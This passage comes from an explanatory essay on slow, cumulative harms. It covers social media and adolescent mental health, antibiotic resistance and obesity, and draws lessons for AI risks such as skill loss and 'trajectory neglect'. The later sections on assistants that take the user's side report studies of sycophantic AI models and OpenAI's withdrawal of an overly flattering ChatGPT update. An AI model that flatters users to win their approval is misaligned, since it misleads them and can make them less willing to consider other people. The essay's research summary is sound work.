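The simplest approach is to compare heavy and light users in existing surveys. A researcher must choose which answers count as well-being and which other differences between people to adjust for, and some combinations of choices will show harm by chance. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran many combinations and examined the results together, a method called specification curve analysis. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's thesis, covers 355,358 adolescents in three datasets. Those who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but use explained at most 0.4% of the variation, a correlation of about −0.06. Orben judged the effects probably too small to warrant a change of policy.

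Such surveys cannot easily show whether technology makes adolescents unhappy or unhappy adolescents use more of it. Braghieri and colleagues addressed this problem by combining the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it opened to the general public.

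Suppose the share of depressed students rose from 25% to 28% at a college that had just gained access to Facebook, and from 25% to 26% over the same months at a college that did not yet have it. The one-point rise at the second college reflects whatever was affecting students everywhere, which leaves two points to attribute to Facebook.

The actual estimate was about that size. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise in depression of 2 percentage points from a baseline of 25%. The effect grew with longer exposure, which ranged up to two and a half years. It was larger for students who lived off campus or weren't in a fraternity or sorority, which fits the idea that Facebook led people to compare their social lives unfavourably with others'.

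The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in parallel at all the colleges, but the first colleges to get Facebook differed from the last. Braghieri and colleagues allowed for steady differences in trend, but a sudden difference could still bias their results. The early site also lacked a feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out.

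Orben's result and this one differ less than they seem to. If half of a group of students had Facebook and it worsened its users' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, Facebook would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in the group's mental health, but two more of every hundred users would be depressed.

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, whose participants were Americans recruited before the 2020 election. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off one platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off it for one week. Both groups later reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks.

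| Design | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 355,358 adolescents | More or less use of digital technology | At most 0.4% of variation in well-being |
| Staggered arrival | American college students | Before and after Facebook, against colleges without it | 0.085 standard deviations worse |
| Facebook deactivation | 19,857 adults | Six weeks off against one | 0.060 standard deviations better |
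| Instagram deactivation | 15,585 adults | Six weeks off against one | 0.041 standard deviations better |

The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

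The participants were all adults, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about teenagers. It also mostly measured the effect of swapping one app for another, because people spent all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, and most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, on other phone apps. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to trust correlations less, whether they suggest harm or safety.

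### What one person's break cannot measure

Someone who leaves Instagram for six weeks still lives among people who use it. In a hypothetical school class, using a platform lowers each pupil's mood by 1 point. Because everyone is on it, the pupils also meet less often after school, which lowers each pupil's mood by another 4 points whether or not they use the platform. A pupil who quits alone gains 1 point but loses 2 by missing the group's plans, and so is 1 point worse off. If the whole class quits, nobody misses any plans and everyone gains 5 points. Researchers who paid individual pupils to quit alone would conclude that the platform was good for them.

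The numbers are invented, and group effects could also be beneficial, for instance if a platform helps a whole class keep in touch. Time is also a problem, because a teenager who has lost friends over several years may not regain them in six weeks away from a phone.

The college study captures group effects because Facebook reached whole campuses. Its estimate is larger than those from the deactivation experiment, but the difference does not isolate the effect of the peer group because the studies also differ in decade, age group, product and questions. Randomly assigning whole schools to limit social media would be a better test of group effects.

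### Haidt and Odgers

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against social media platforms in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to calm the anxious generation*, he argues that social media is severely harming the young and that parents overprotect children in the physical world and underprotect them online.

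The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book for Nature in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She wrote that science did not support the book's repeated suggestion that digital technologies are rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. She also warned that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes. Mutz and Wu described a similar danger with trade and automation, where people notice a real harm but ask for the wrong remedy.

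The peer-group argument is probably the best reply on Haidt's side. If a whole generation moved its social life online at once, studies that compare individuals within that generation will miss much of the harm. The college study by Braghieri and colleagues gives this some support. They calculate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, under what they call relatively strong assumptions.

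Critics can answer that even if the assumptions hold, three-quarters of the rise would still have other causes. They can also object that hidden group effects could be used to explain away any weak result, so researchers need to measure them before counting them as evidence. The effect of deactivating Facebook also looks small beside the national trend. It is about a sixth of the 0.37 standard deviations by which young people's emotional state worsened between 2008 and 2022, though that decline was measured on a different index.

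Some of the disagreement is about which claim needs proving. Odgers disputes the claim that social media caused an epidemic, which could be false even if the platforms harm many children. The evidence for some harm is much better than the evidence that social media explains most of the decline. Whether some harm justifies an age limit depends on how much the children who benefit from the platforms would lose, and none of these studies measured that.

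### From the first warnings to the trials of 2026

Widespread warnings came more than a decade after Facebook began. In 2017, the psychologist Jean Twenge published a book about the decline in young people's mental health. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's internal research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and a US Senate committee held a hearing on social media and mental health. The US Surgeon General issued an advisory in 2023 that cited the college study, and a group of American states sued Meta the same year.

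Australia passed a law in 2024 requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. It took effect in December 2025, and Britain, France, Spain and others have moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The same article describes a study of 408 Australian adolescents in which more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months later, some through fake or borrowed accounts.

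The Australian regulator's figures are similar. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator blames weak age checks. The small drop in use also makes the law a poor test, for now, of whether social media does harm. If giving it up improved a child's mood by 0.2 standard deviations, a 4.4-percentage-point fall in use would raise the average for all children by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

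In the United States, the turning point was a Los Angeles jury trial in the case of a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively as a child. Federal law protects companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube, including infinite scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that her lawyers showed the jury. One, about winning over teenagers, contained the line "we must bring them in as tweens". The companies pointed to medical records of abuse at home and said Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

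On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to Kaley, not whether the platforms were the only or even the main cause. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently found against the companies (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when the remaining defendant, Snap, settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

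In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported. The main settlement, which needed court approval, would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Meta would also have to hide like counts from them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

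These terms are better suited than one family's rules to a harm that works through a peer group, because they apply to all of Meta's young users at once. Hiding likes also removes one basis for comparison. But teenagers can switch to other apps, as the adults in the deactivation experiment did. Meta (2026) made this point when it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, though it has a commercial reason to want its competitors restricted. Under the settlement, the daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms.

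### Did evidence or blame move policy?

The American states sued in 2023 and Australia passed its law in 2024, before Allcott and colleagues published the largest experiment. That experiment found small effects, and the dispute continued, so agreement among researchers cannot explain when governments acted. Research still played some part, since the Surgeon General cited the college study.

Meanwhile, people had learned a lot about how the companies behaved. An internal memo about recruiting children can make Meta look culpable, even though it cannot show how much Instagram harms the average teenager. When the states settled, Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., accused Meta of having "intentionally exploited kids for profit", in a statement quoted by News From The States. The public could also identify individual victims. Lori Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee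 had died by suicide, attended the Los Angeles trial and called for new laws. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC credits years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general, though EPIC is itself an advocacy group and may be inclined to think that advocacy worked.

The blame explanation fits the dates better than the evidence explanation, but trials may have come in 2026 because the legal argument was new, whatever the public felt. Kaley's lawyers reached a jury partly because they had found a way around the law that protects platforms.

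Every lawsuit will also feature a culprit and a victim, because courts need someone to sue and someone to compensate. Victims may matter most as plaintiffs. Naming a victim added little or nothing to donations in the charity experiments, but Kaley's case could not have gone ahead without a plaintiff. Families are also suing chatbot companies. Someone who has slowly lost confidence in their own judgement would find it much harder to show a court what they had lost, and when.

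### Trajectory neglect

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies this history to AI. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. This happens because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the replies may make it harder for the person to consider any other view of the disagreement.

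Li and colleagues name three obstacles to seeing such harms. The first is salience, since a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, while a gradual loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. The second is attribution. A lonely person may use an assistant because they are lonely, become lonelier because of it, or both. Kaley's lawyers and Meta's had a similar disagreement about her home life and her phone. The third is measurement, because researchers must decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline. Averages can also hide the people who suffer. In a study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, more social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest.

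They compare feeds with conversation step by step:

| Step | Social media feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, viewing time | Requests, corrections, personal disclosures |
| Inference | What is likely to interest the user | The user's goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Personalisation | Choosing and ranking existing posts | Tailoring explanations, questions and advice |
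| Influence | Exposure to posts, reactions and group norms | Reassurance, recommendations and dialogue |
| Updating | New rankings and new choices by the user | Changes to context or memory, then the next request |

An assistant can write a new answer to the user's latest objection, whereas a feed mainly selects from existing content. With memory switched on, an assistant can also carry a mistaken assumption from one session, or one part of someone's life, into another. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this could tighten the feedback loop. They state that the comparison identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not prove that repeated AI use is harmful.

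The direct evidence on chatbot harm is still thin. In a four-week randomised trial by Fang and others, the assigned types of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to participants' outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so this finding, like the early surveys of social media, can't show whether heavier use was the cause.

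Li and colleagues offer no measurements of neglect either. Their claim is about safety discussions and assessments, so the polls in which more people worry about misinformation and jobs than about extinction do not refute it. One way to begin measuring neglect would be to count how many published safety tests follow the same users for a month or longer. Longer tests raise a privacy problem, because detecting a harmful pattern can mean storing months of private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore want consent, limits on how long companies keep the data, and more demanding tests for a personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

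AI may be harder to study than Facebook was in one respect. Facebook reached colleges at different times, which let Braghieri and colleagues compare them, but ChatGPT became available to most of the world at once. However, schools and employers are still introducing their own assistants on different dates. If they record those dates and survey people the same way before and after, researchers could repeat the college comparison and measure effects even on people who never use the assistant.

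## Antibiotic resistance and obesity as comparisons

Antibiotic resistance and obesity both grew out of ordinary choices that made sense to the people making them. A patient with a bad cough takes an antibiotic that might help, and a tired parent buys a cheap meal that the children like. One pill or one meal does no noticeable harm. The main difference is that resistance mostly hurts people other than the one who took the antibiotic, while excess weight mostly hurts the person who gains it. Slow AI harms could fall mostly on the people making the choices or mostly on others.

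### How antibiotics favour resistant bacteria

Bacteria mutate as they multiply, and occasionally a mutation lets one survive a drug. They can also pass resistance genes to each other. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition, an effect biologists call selection pressure. Boin and colleagues list overprescribing antibiotics as an example of a creeping crisis.

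Suppose an infection of one million bacteria includes ten that a drug cannot kill. Each course of the drug kills 99.9% of the others, and the survivors grow back to a million before the next course.

| | Resistant share before | Susceptible survivors | Resistant survivors | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course | 0.001% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Second course | 1% | 990 | 9,900 | 91% |

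The first course looks almost completely successful, but it multiplies the resistant share by a thousand. After the second course, the drug is nearly useless. Real infections are more complicated, because the immune system kills many of the survivors and resistance often slows a bacterium's growth. But the patient can pass resistant bacteria to someone who has never taken the drug.

Doctors cannot avoid this entirely. In WBHM's *We're losing the fight against drug-resistant infections*, Kevin Ikuta, an infectious-disease physician at UCLA, describes treatment as a battle people are "trying to lose as slowly as possible". Doctors could slow the loss by prescribing fewer unnecessary antibiotics. Smith and Buchan (2023), in *Skewed perception of personal behaviour as a contributor to antibiotic resistance*, cite an estimate that about half of antimicrobial prescriptions are unnecessary, and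 a study of early 2020 in which around 70% of COVID-19 patients received antibiotics, though only 7% also had a bacterial infection. A doctor who can't yet rule out bacteria has a good reason to prescribe, since the patient benefits if the infection is bacterial and most of the harm from an unnecessary prescription falls on strangers.

### The belief that the body becomes resistant

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2015) surveyed about 10,000 people in twelve countries and found widespread confusion about how antibiotic resistance works. According to CIDRAP's *WHO survey shows antibiotic resistance myths common* (2015), 76% thought the body becomes resistant to the drugs, when in fact the bacteria do.

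The mistaken belief that resistance develops in the body makes it seem like a personal risk. If the belief were true, people could protect themselves by taking few antibiotics, and those who took too many would harm only themselves. Consistent with this belief, WHO found that 44% of respondents thought resistance was a problem only for people who take antibiotics regularly, and 66% thought that nobody who takes them as prescribed is at risk. Someone who believes all of this could worry about resistance and still see no reason to skip a doubtful prescription for other people's sake.

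About two-thirds of respondents to the WHO survey knew that antibiotic resistance could affect them or their families. But 57% felt there was not much they could do to stop it, and 64% expected medical experts to solve the problem before it became too serious. The survey covered only two countries in each WHO region, so its percentages do not describe the whole world.

Many people still think that the body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant to antibiotics. *Antibiotic Knowledge, Antibiotic Resistance Knowledge, and Antibiotic Use* found that 71% of the Bangkok residents surveyed thought so. *Antibiotic Knowledge and Non-Prescription Antibiotic Use Among Jordanian Adults* found the same belief in Jordan. It also reports that 77% thought resistance could affect them and their families, yet 42% thought it was not a problem for Jordan. The belief was less common in France in 2024, where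 Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, report that just over a quarter held it. But 41% of French adults had never heard of antibiotic resistance, so they may have had no view on how it works.

In March 2024, 42% of people in Britain were concerned for themselves about antibiotic resistance, according to Ipsos' *Public holds misconceptions about antibiotic resistance*. In the same survey, 26% thought there was nothing they could personally do about it, and 28% weren't sure.

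People's behaviour can improve even while they remain confused. ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency, reported that the share of Europeans who knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses rose from 36% in 2009 to 43% in 2016. In 2022 almost half still thought antibiotics could work against viruses, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and ECDC publish data to improve understanding of antimicrobial resistance*. Yet only 23% had taken antibiotics by mouth in the previous year, the lowest share since the surveys began in 2009. The pandemic may have helped by reducing other infections. Doctors also control most of the supply, so a government can reduce use by persuading them, without first correcting the public's beliefs.

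### A name that fails to alarm

Experts usually call the problem antimicrobial resistance, or AMR, which also covers drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites. Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, tested whether the name itself is part of the difficulty. They asked 237 Americans and 924 Britons to rate 40 health terms from 1 to 7 for risk. Participants then took a vocabulary test and went through a list of 80 terms, picking out the ones they had rated. These are the British results for the six names in common use:

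| Term | Average risk rating | Recognised later |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.88 | 82% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.69 | 91% |
| Superbugs | 5.60 | 88% |
| Bacterial resistance | 5.14 | 89% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.93 | 83% |
| AMR | 4.13 | 81% |

Cancer scored 6.65, while "AMR" scored among the lowest of all 40 terms, close to diarrhoea and chicken pox. Its ratings also varied only half as much as those of the other five names. Many people probably chose 4, the middle of the scale, because they did not know what the letters stood for. The low score may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the abbreviation more than a lack of concern about the danger.

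In these surveys everyone rated every term, so they could not show whether a better name would change anyone's behaviour. *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension* (Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a randomised experiment. Each of 4,296 British adults saw one of four posters, identical except for the name in the title. People who saw "Antibiotic Resistance" agreed with 86% of statements about how serious the problem was, against 81% for those who saw "Antimicrobial Resistance - AMR". They were also more likely to remember the poster (79% against 72%). The difference was much larger among people who had been unfamiliar with the idea (77% against 59%).

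The new name did not change the most important choice, which was whether to ask for antibiotics when they probably weren't needed. About 9% of people said they would ask for them for a cough and sore throat of the kind a virus causes, whichever poster they had seen. A better name may have made people less willing to stop a course of antibiotics early, but only 376 people answered that question and the result was borderline. All four posters also told people to use antibiotics only when needed, so the name may have had little further effect.

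Even with the worst name, more than 80% of respondents agreed that resistance was serious. People readily say so when asked, so their answers are weak evidence of how they will act, and the same is true of polls on AI and jobs. "Epistemic degradation" and "gradual disempowerment" are at least as abstract as "antimicrobial resistance", and a test like Krockow and colleagues' would show how much alarm they cause. Based on Grailey and colleagues' evidence, better names would probably raise stated concern by a few points and change little else.

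### How many people die of resistance

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that bacterial resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. The first figure counts deaths that would have been avoided if drugs had worked against the same infections, and the second counts those that would have been avoided if the patients had not been infected.

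Suppose that 1,000 patients have resistant infections and 377 of them die. If the same infections had been treatable, 300 would have died, so resistance caused 77 deaths. If the patients had had no infection, 150 would have died, so 227 deaths are associated with resistance.

The 150 is invented, but the other two rates come from a study of almost 9,500 patients with severe hospital infections in Asia, described in Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*. The researchers compared patients who had resistant infections with similar patients who had non-resistant ones. They concluded that resistance caused 19.8% of deaths from these infections, nearly double the earlier modelled estimate of 10.5%. In the high-income hospitals they found little or no difference, perhaps because doctors there have other drugs they can use.

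WHO warned in November 2026 that resistant infections could cause up to 39 million deaths in total by 2050, or a little over 1.5 million a year (Shetty, 2026, *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*). Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths caused by resistance in 2050. A better-known forecast from a 2014 review, 10 million deaths a year by 2050, is more than five times as high, and scientists have criticized it.

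Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and above. Naghavi and colleagues link the decline among children to infection prevention, for which vaccines and clean water are important. They also estimate that better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one major group of bacteria could prevent 11 million. The 92 million figure is larger than WHO's 39 million because better care would also save people whose infections are not resistant.

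### Deaths that certificates do not mention

Death certificates rarely list antibiotic resistance as a cause of death. Baltas, Rawson and colleagues (2024), in *Antimicrobial resistance and death certification*, examined all 758 deaths in a group of London hospitals in 2022. Two investigators reviewed the records of patients with positive laboratory samples and judged that resistance had caused 32 of the deaths. None of those 32 death certificates mentioned resistance, and 12 did not mention an infection at all.

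Part of the reason is how officials classify deaths. A leukaemia patient may catch a resistant infection in hospital and die of it, but health statistics usually record only one cause for each death, often the illness that brought the patient in. *Insights of SEDRIC, the Surveillance and Epidemiology of Drug-Resistant Infections Consortium* warns that such records probably miss many deaths from resistant infections. The International Classification of Diseases has codes for resistance, but *Global disease burden due to antibiotic resistance* notes that doctors rarely use them.

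There is also doubt about what to write, because patients with resistant infections are often very ill already and some would have died anyway. In 18 of the 32 London cases, the bacteria belonged to species naturally resistant to the drug the patient first received. Those patients died because effective treatment came too late, which can happen even if resistance never spreads. Only the other 14 deaths, or 1.8% of the total, involved the acquired resistance that public campaigns warn about.

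Antibiotic resistance kills many people, but few of their families know that it was the cause. The victims' records could in principle identify them, whereas no such records exist for the tumours that doctors missed in the colonoscopy study.

The statistics are also too patchy to show clearly whether antibiotic resistance is getting worse. WHO found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its surveillance system was resistant in 2023, but 48% of countries did not report, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now estimates that drug-resistant pathogens kill more than 39,000 Americans a year. It has changed its methods so much that it warns against comparing most of its new figures with earlier ones, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026).

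Countries have been working on national plans against antibiotic resistance for ten years. Nearly nine in ten now have one, but only 42 countries fund, use and check theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

### Which AI harms resemble resistance

The closest parallel to antibiotic overuse is publishing AI-written articles without checking them. Doing so saves the person who posts the article an hour but harms readers who believe its mistakes. One such article hardly matters, but if enough people post them, everyone has to spend more time checking what they read, including people who never use AI. As with antibiotics, one person's restraint mostly benefits others, so appeals to self-interest won't achieve much.

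Loss of skill fits the comparison with antibiotic resistance less well, because it harms other people only indirectly. A person who stops practising mental arithmetic does not make a neighbour worse at it. Others suffer when, for instance, a profession trains too few beginners and later runs short of experts.

Even for published text, the comparison with antibiotic resistance fails in two ways. In many countries patients need a prescription for antibiotics, so governments can train and monitor the small group of professionals who prescribe them. People can use an AI assistant without going through any such group. Laboratories can also find out within days whether a drug works against a bacterium, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a society has become worse at telling true from false.

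### Fifty years of weight gain

Obesity is a better comparison for harms that fall on the user. Doctors usually define it as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. National surveys that weigh and measure Americans found that 15% of adults were obese in the late 1970s, 31% in 1999–2000 and 42% in 2017–2018. Worldwide, more than a billion people were obese by 2022.

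The American obesity rate has since stopped rising. It was 40% in the 2021–2023 survey, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Gallup, which asks people to report their own height and weight, found a drop from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. Injected weight-loss drugs came into wide use over roughly the same years, and in 2025 about 12% of American adults told Gallup they had taken one.

Those drugs could account for the whole decline. A person who loses 15% of their weight drops below the obesity threshold of 30 if their body mass index started under about 35 (30 / 0.85 ≈ 35.3). If roughly a quarter of the people who took the drugs dropped below the threshold, the national rate would fall by three percentage points. This calculation shows only that the drugs are a possible explanation, since other habits may have changed too.

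### What 240 extra kilocalories a day does

Hall, Sacks and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*, built a mathematical model of how weight responds to diet. For an average adult it gives a simple rule. Every 24 extra kilocalories a day eventually add about 1 kg, so

eventual weight gain in kg = extra kilocalories per day / 24

Eating an extra 240 kilocalories a day, about as much as a chocolate bar, eventually adds 10 kg. The gain stops there because a heavier body uses more energy, and at that weight it uses all of the extra 240. About half of the gain comes in the first year and 95% within three years.

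An older rule of thumb ignores this adjustment. It treats each kilogram of weight as about 7,700 stored kilocalories, so that the same chocolate bar adds weight at a constant rate for ever:

| Time | Gain in Hall's model | Gain under the older rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 kg | 11 kg |
| 3 years | 9.5 kg | 34 kg |
| 10 years | 10 kg | 114 kg |

The model implies that one lasting change in diet can't keep adding weight for decades. People who keep gaining must be eating more and more or moving less and less. Someone who gains half a kilogram a year needs to add only about 12 kilocalories to their daily intake each year, which is less than a teaspoon of sugar and too little for almost anyone to notice. After twenty years, they are 10 kg heavier and eat about 240 kilocalories a day more than they used to.

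The same distinction matters for AI. A person who hands a fixed set of tasks to an assistant may stop losing skills once the ones those tasks used have faded, but someone who hands over slightly more each year could keep losing skills for decades. Researchers cannot distinguish these two patterns with short trials.

### A diet that made people eat more

In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Hall and colleagues tested whether the food itself can make people overeat. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and mostly unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked.

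People ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kg. If they kept eating that much more for years, the 24-kilocalorie rule implies a weight difference of about 21 kg, but two weeks is too short to tell whether they would. The trial also doesn't identify what made people eat more. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per mouthful because much of the added fibre was in the drinks.

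Participants ate more of the ultra-processed food but rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so asking people what they enjoy would have missed the effect. A company can benefit from the effect without understanding it. If it keeps the recipes that sell best, it may end up with food that people overeat, whatever its staff intended.

### When heavier bodies look normal

As people get heavier, they may also revise their idea of a normal body, which would be a shifting baseline. In *Is he a healthy weight?* (2014), Robinson and Kirkham found that people who had just looked at photographs of obese young men were more likely to judge an overweight man to be a healthy weight.

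Muttarak (2018) looked for a similar drift outside the laboratory in *Normalization of Plus Size and the Danger of Unseen Overweight and Obesity in England*. Between 1997 and 2015, the share of overweight and obese people who thought their weight was about right or too low rose from 48% to 58% among men and from 25% to 31% among women. This fits the photograph experiment, although campaigns against weight stigma could also have changed how people answered.

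In *Perceived weight status and risk of weight gain across life in US and UK adults*, Robinson, Hunger and Daly (2015) followed American and British adults for years and found that those who considered themselves overweight went on to gain more weight than those who did not, whether or not they were right. Some may have eaten more because of the stress of feeling fat, and others may already have known that they gained weight easily. Noticing a slow harm did not protect people from it, so a campaign that tells heavy users of AI how dependent they have become might fail unless it also gives them something practical to do.

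### Assistants that take the user's side

An AI company can tune its product for approval much as a food company tunes a recipe for sales. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and take their side.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery from AI affects people. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply. In the other, they chatted with an AI about a real conflict in their lives. The researchers randomly assigned participants to flattering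 or non-flattering replies.

People who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. They also trusted that version more, rated its answers as better and were more likely to say they would use it again. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed users' attention to their own side, but they describe the analysis as exploratory.

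The experiments measured intentions straight after a single exchange, so nobody knows whether the participants went on to apologise less or to use AI more. Refusing to apologise is also sometimes right. Still, people preferred the version that made them less willing to make peace. This is consistent with the thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected, and it is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned.

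The comparison with food has two limits. Hall's participants overate food that they did not rate as more pleasant, whereas Cheng's participants knowingly preferred the flattering assistant, so a company that only asked its users what they liked would keep the flattery. Flattery also harms people other than the user, such as a friend who never gets an apology, much as an unnecessary antibiotic harms strangers.

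### Trials of companion chatbots

Years of flattery matter more than flattery in a single conversation, but the longest trials of chatbot use have lasted only weeks. These trials have mostly found mild effects. De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person, and that the relief recurred with each day's use over a week. A snack also relieves hunger every time, so a week of relief is little evidence of what happens over years.

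Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day, and found no significant effect on their social lives after three weeks. But a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Six weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 4,000 people in each group.

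The four-week trial by Fang and others was larger, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was and whether the conversations were personal. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who used none. Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes, but people chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

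To test the effects of heavy chatbot use directly, researchers would have to assign how much people use chatbots, as Hall assigned diets. They could pay half of a group of heavy users to cut their time with a companion chatbot by two-thirds for six months, and compare how often the two halves saw friends.

### Weight-loss drugs and other technical remedies

The new weight-loss drugs show that a technical remedy for a slow harm can be found even after decades of failed advice. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), Wilding and colleagues gave 1,961 people either the drug or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those on semaglutide had lost 15% of their weight on average, and those on the placebo 2%. The drug imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite, so people eat less without anyone first having to change the food supply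 or settle who is to blame for it.

The drug remedy for obesity came late, and patients have to keep taking it. Obesity in the United States had been rising for about forty years when regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and many people had already died of the consequences. Wilding and colleagues followed some trial participants for a year after they stopped treatment and found that they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Antibiotics also began as a technical remedy, and overuse is making them less effective.

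No drug restores a skill or the habit of deciding for oneself. The nearest equivalent would be changing the assistant, which seems feasible for flattery, since Cheng and colleagues tested a less flattering version. The obstacle is commercial, because people preferred the more flattering version. Unlike patients who seek out semaglutide to lose weight, few users will ask for an assistant that disagrees with them more.

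Developers do sometimes act, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the assistant had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Users noticed the flattery because the assistant had changed almost overnight, and they could compare it with the version they had used the week before. If the flattery had increased by the same amount over twenty small updates, they would not have had that comparison.

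## Why biodiversity loss gets less attention than climate change

Newspapers publish far more about climate change than about biodiversity loss, the decline in the variety and abundance of living things. Both harms are slow and have millions of contributors, so slowness alone cannot explain the difference. Comparing them may show what else draws attention to a creeping risk.

### Counting articles, papers and grants

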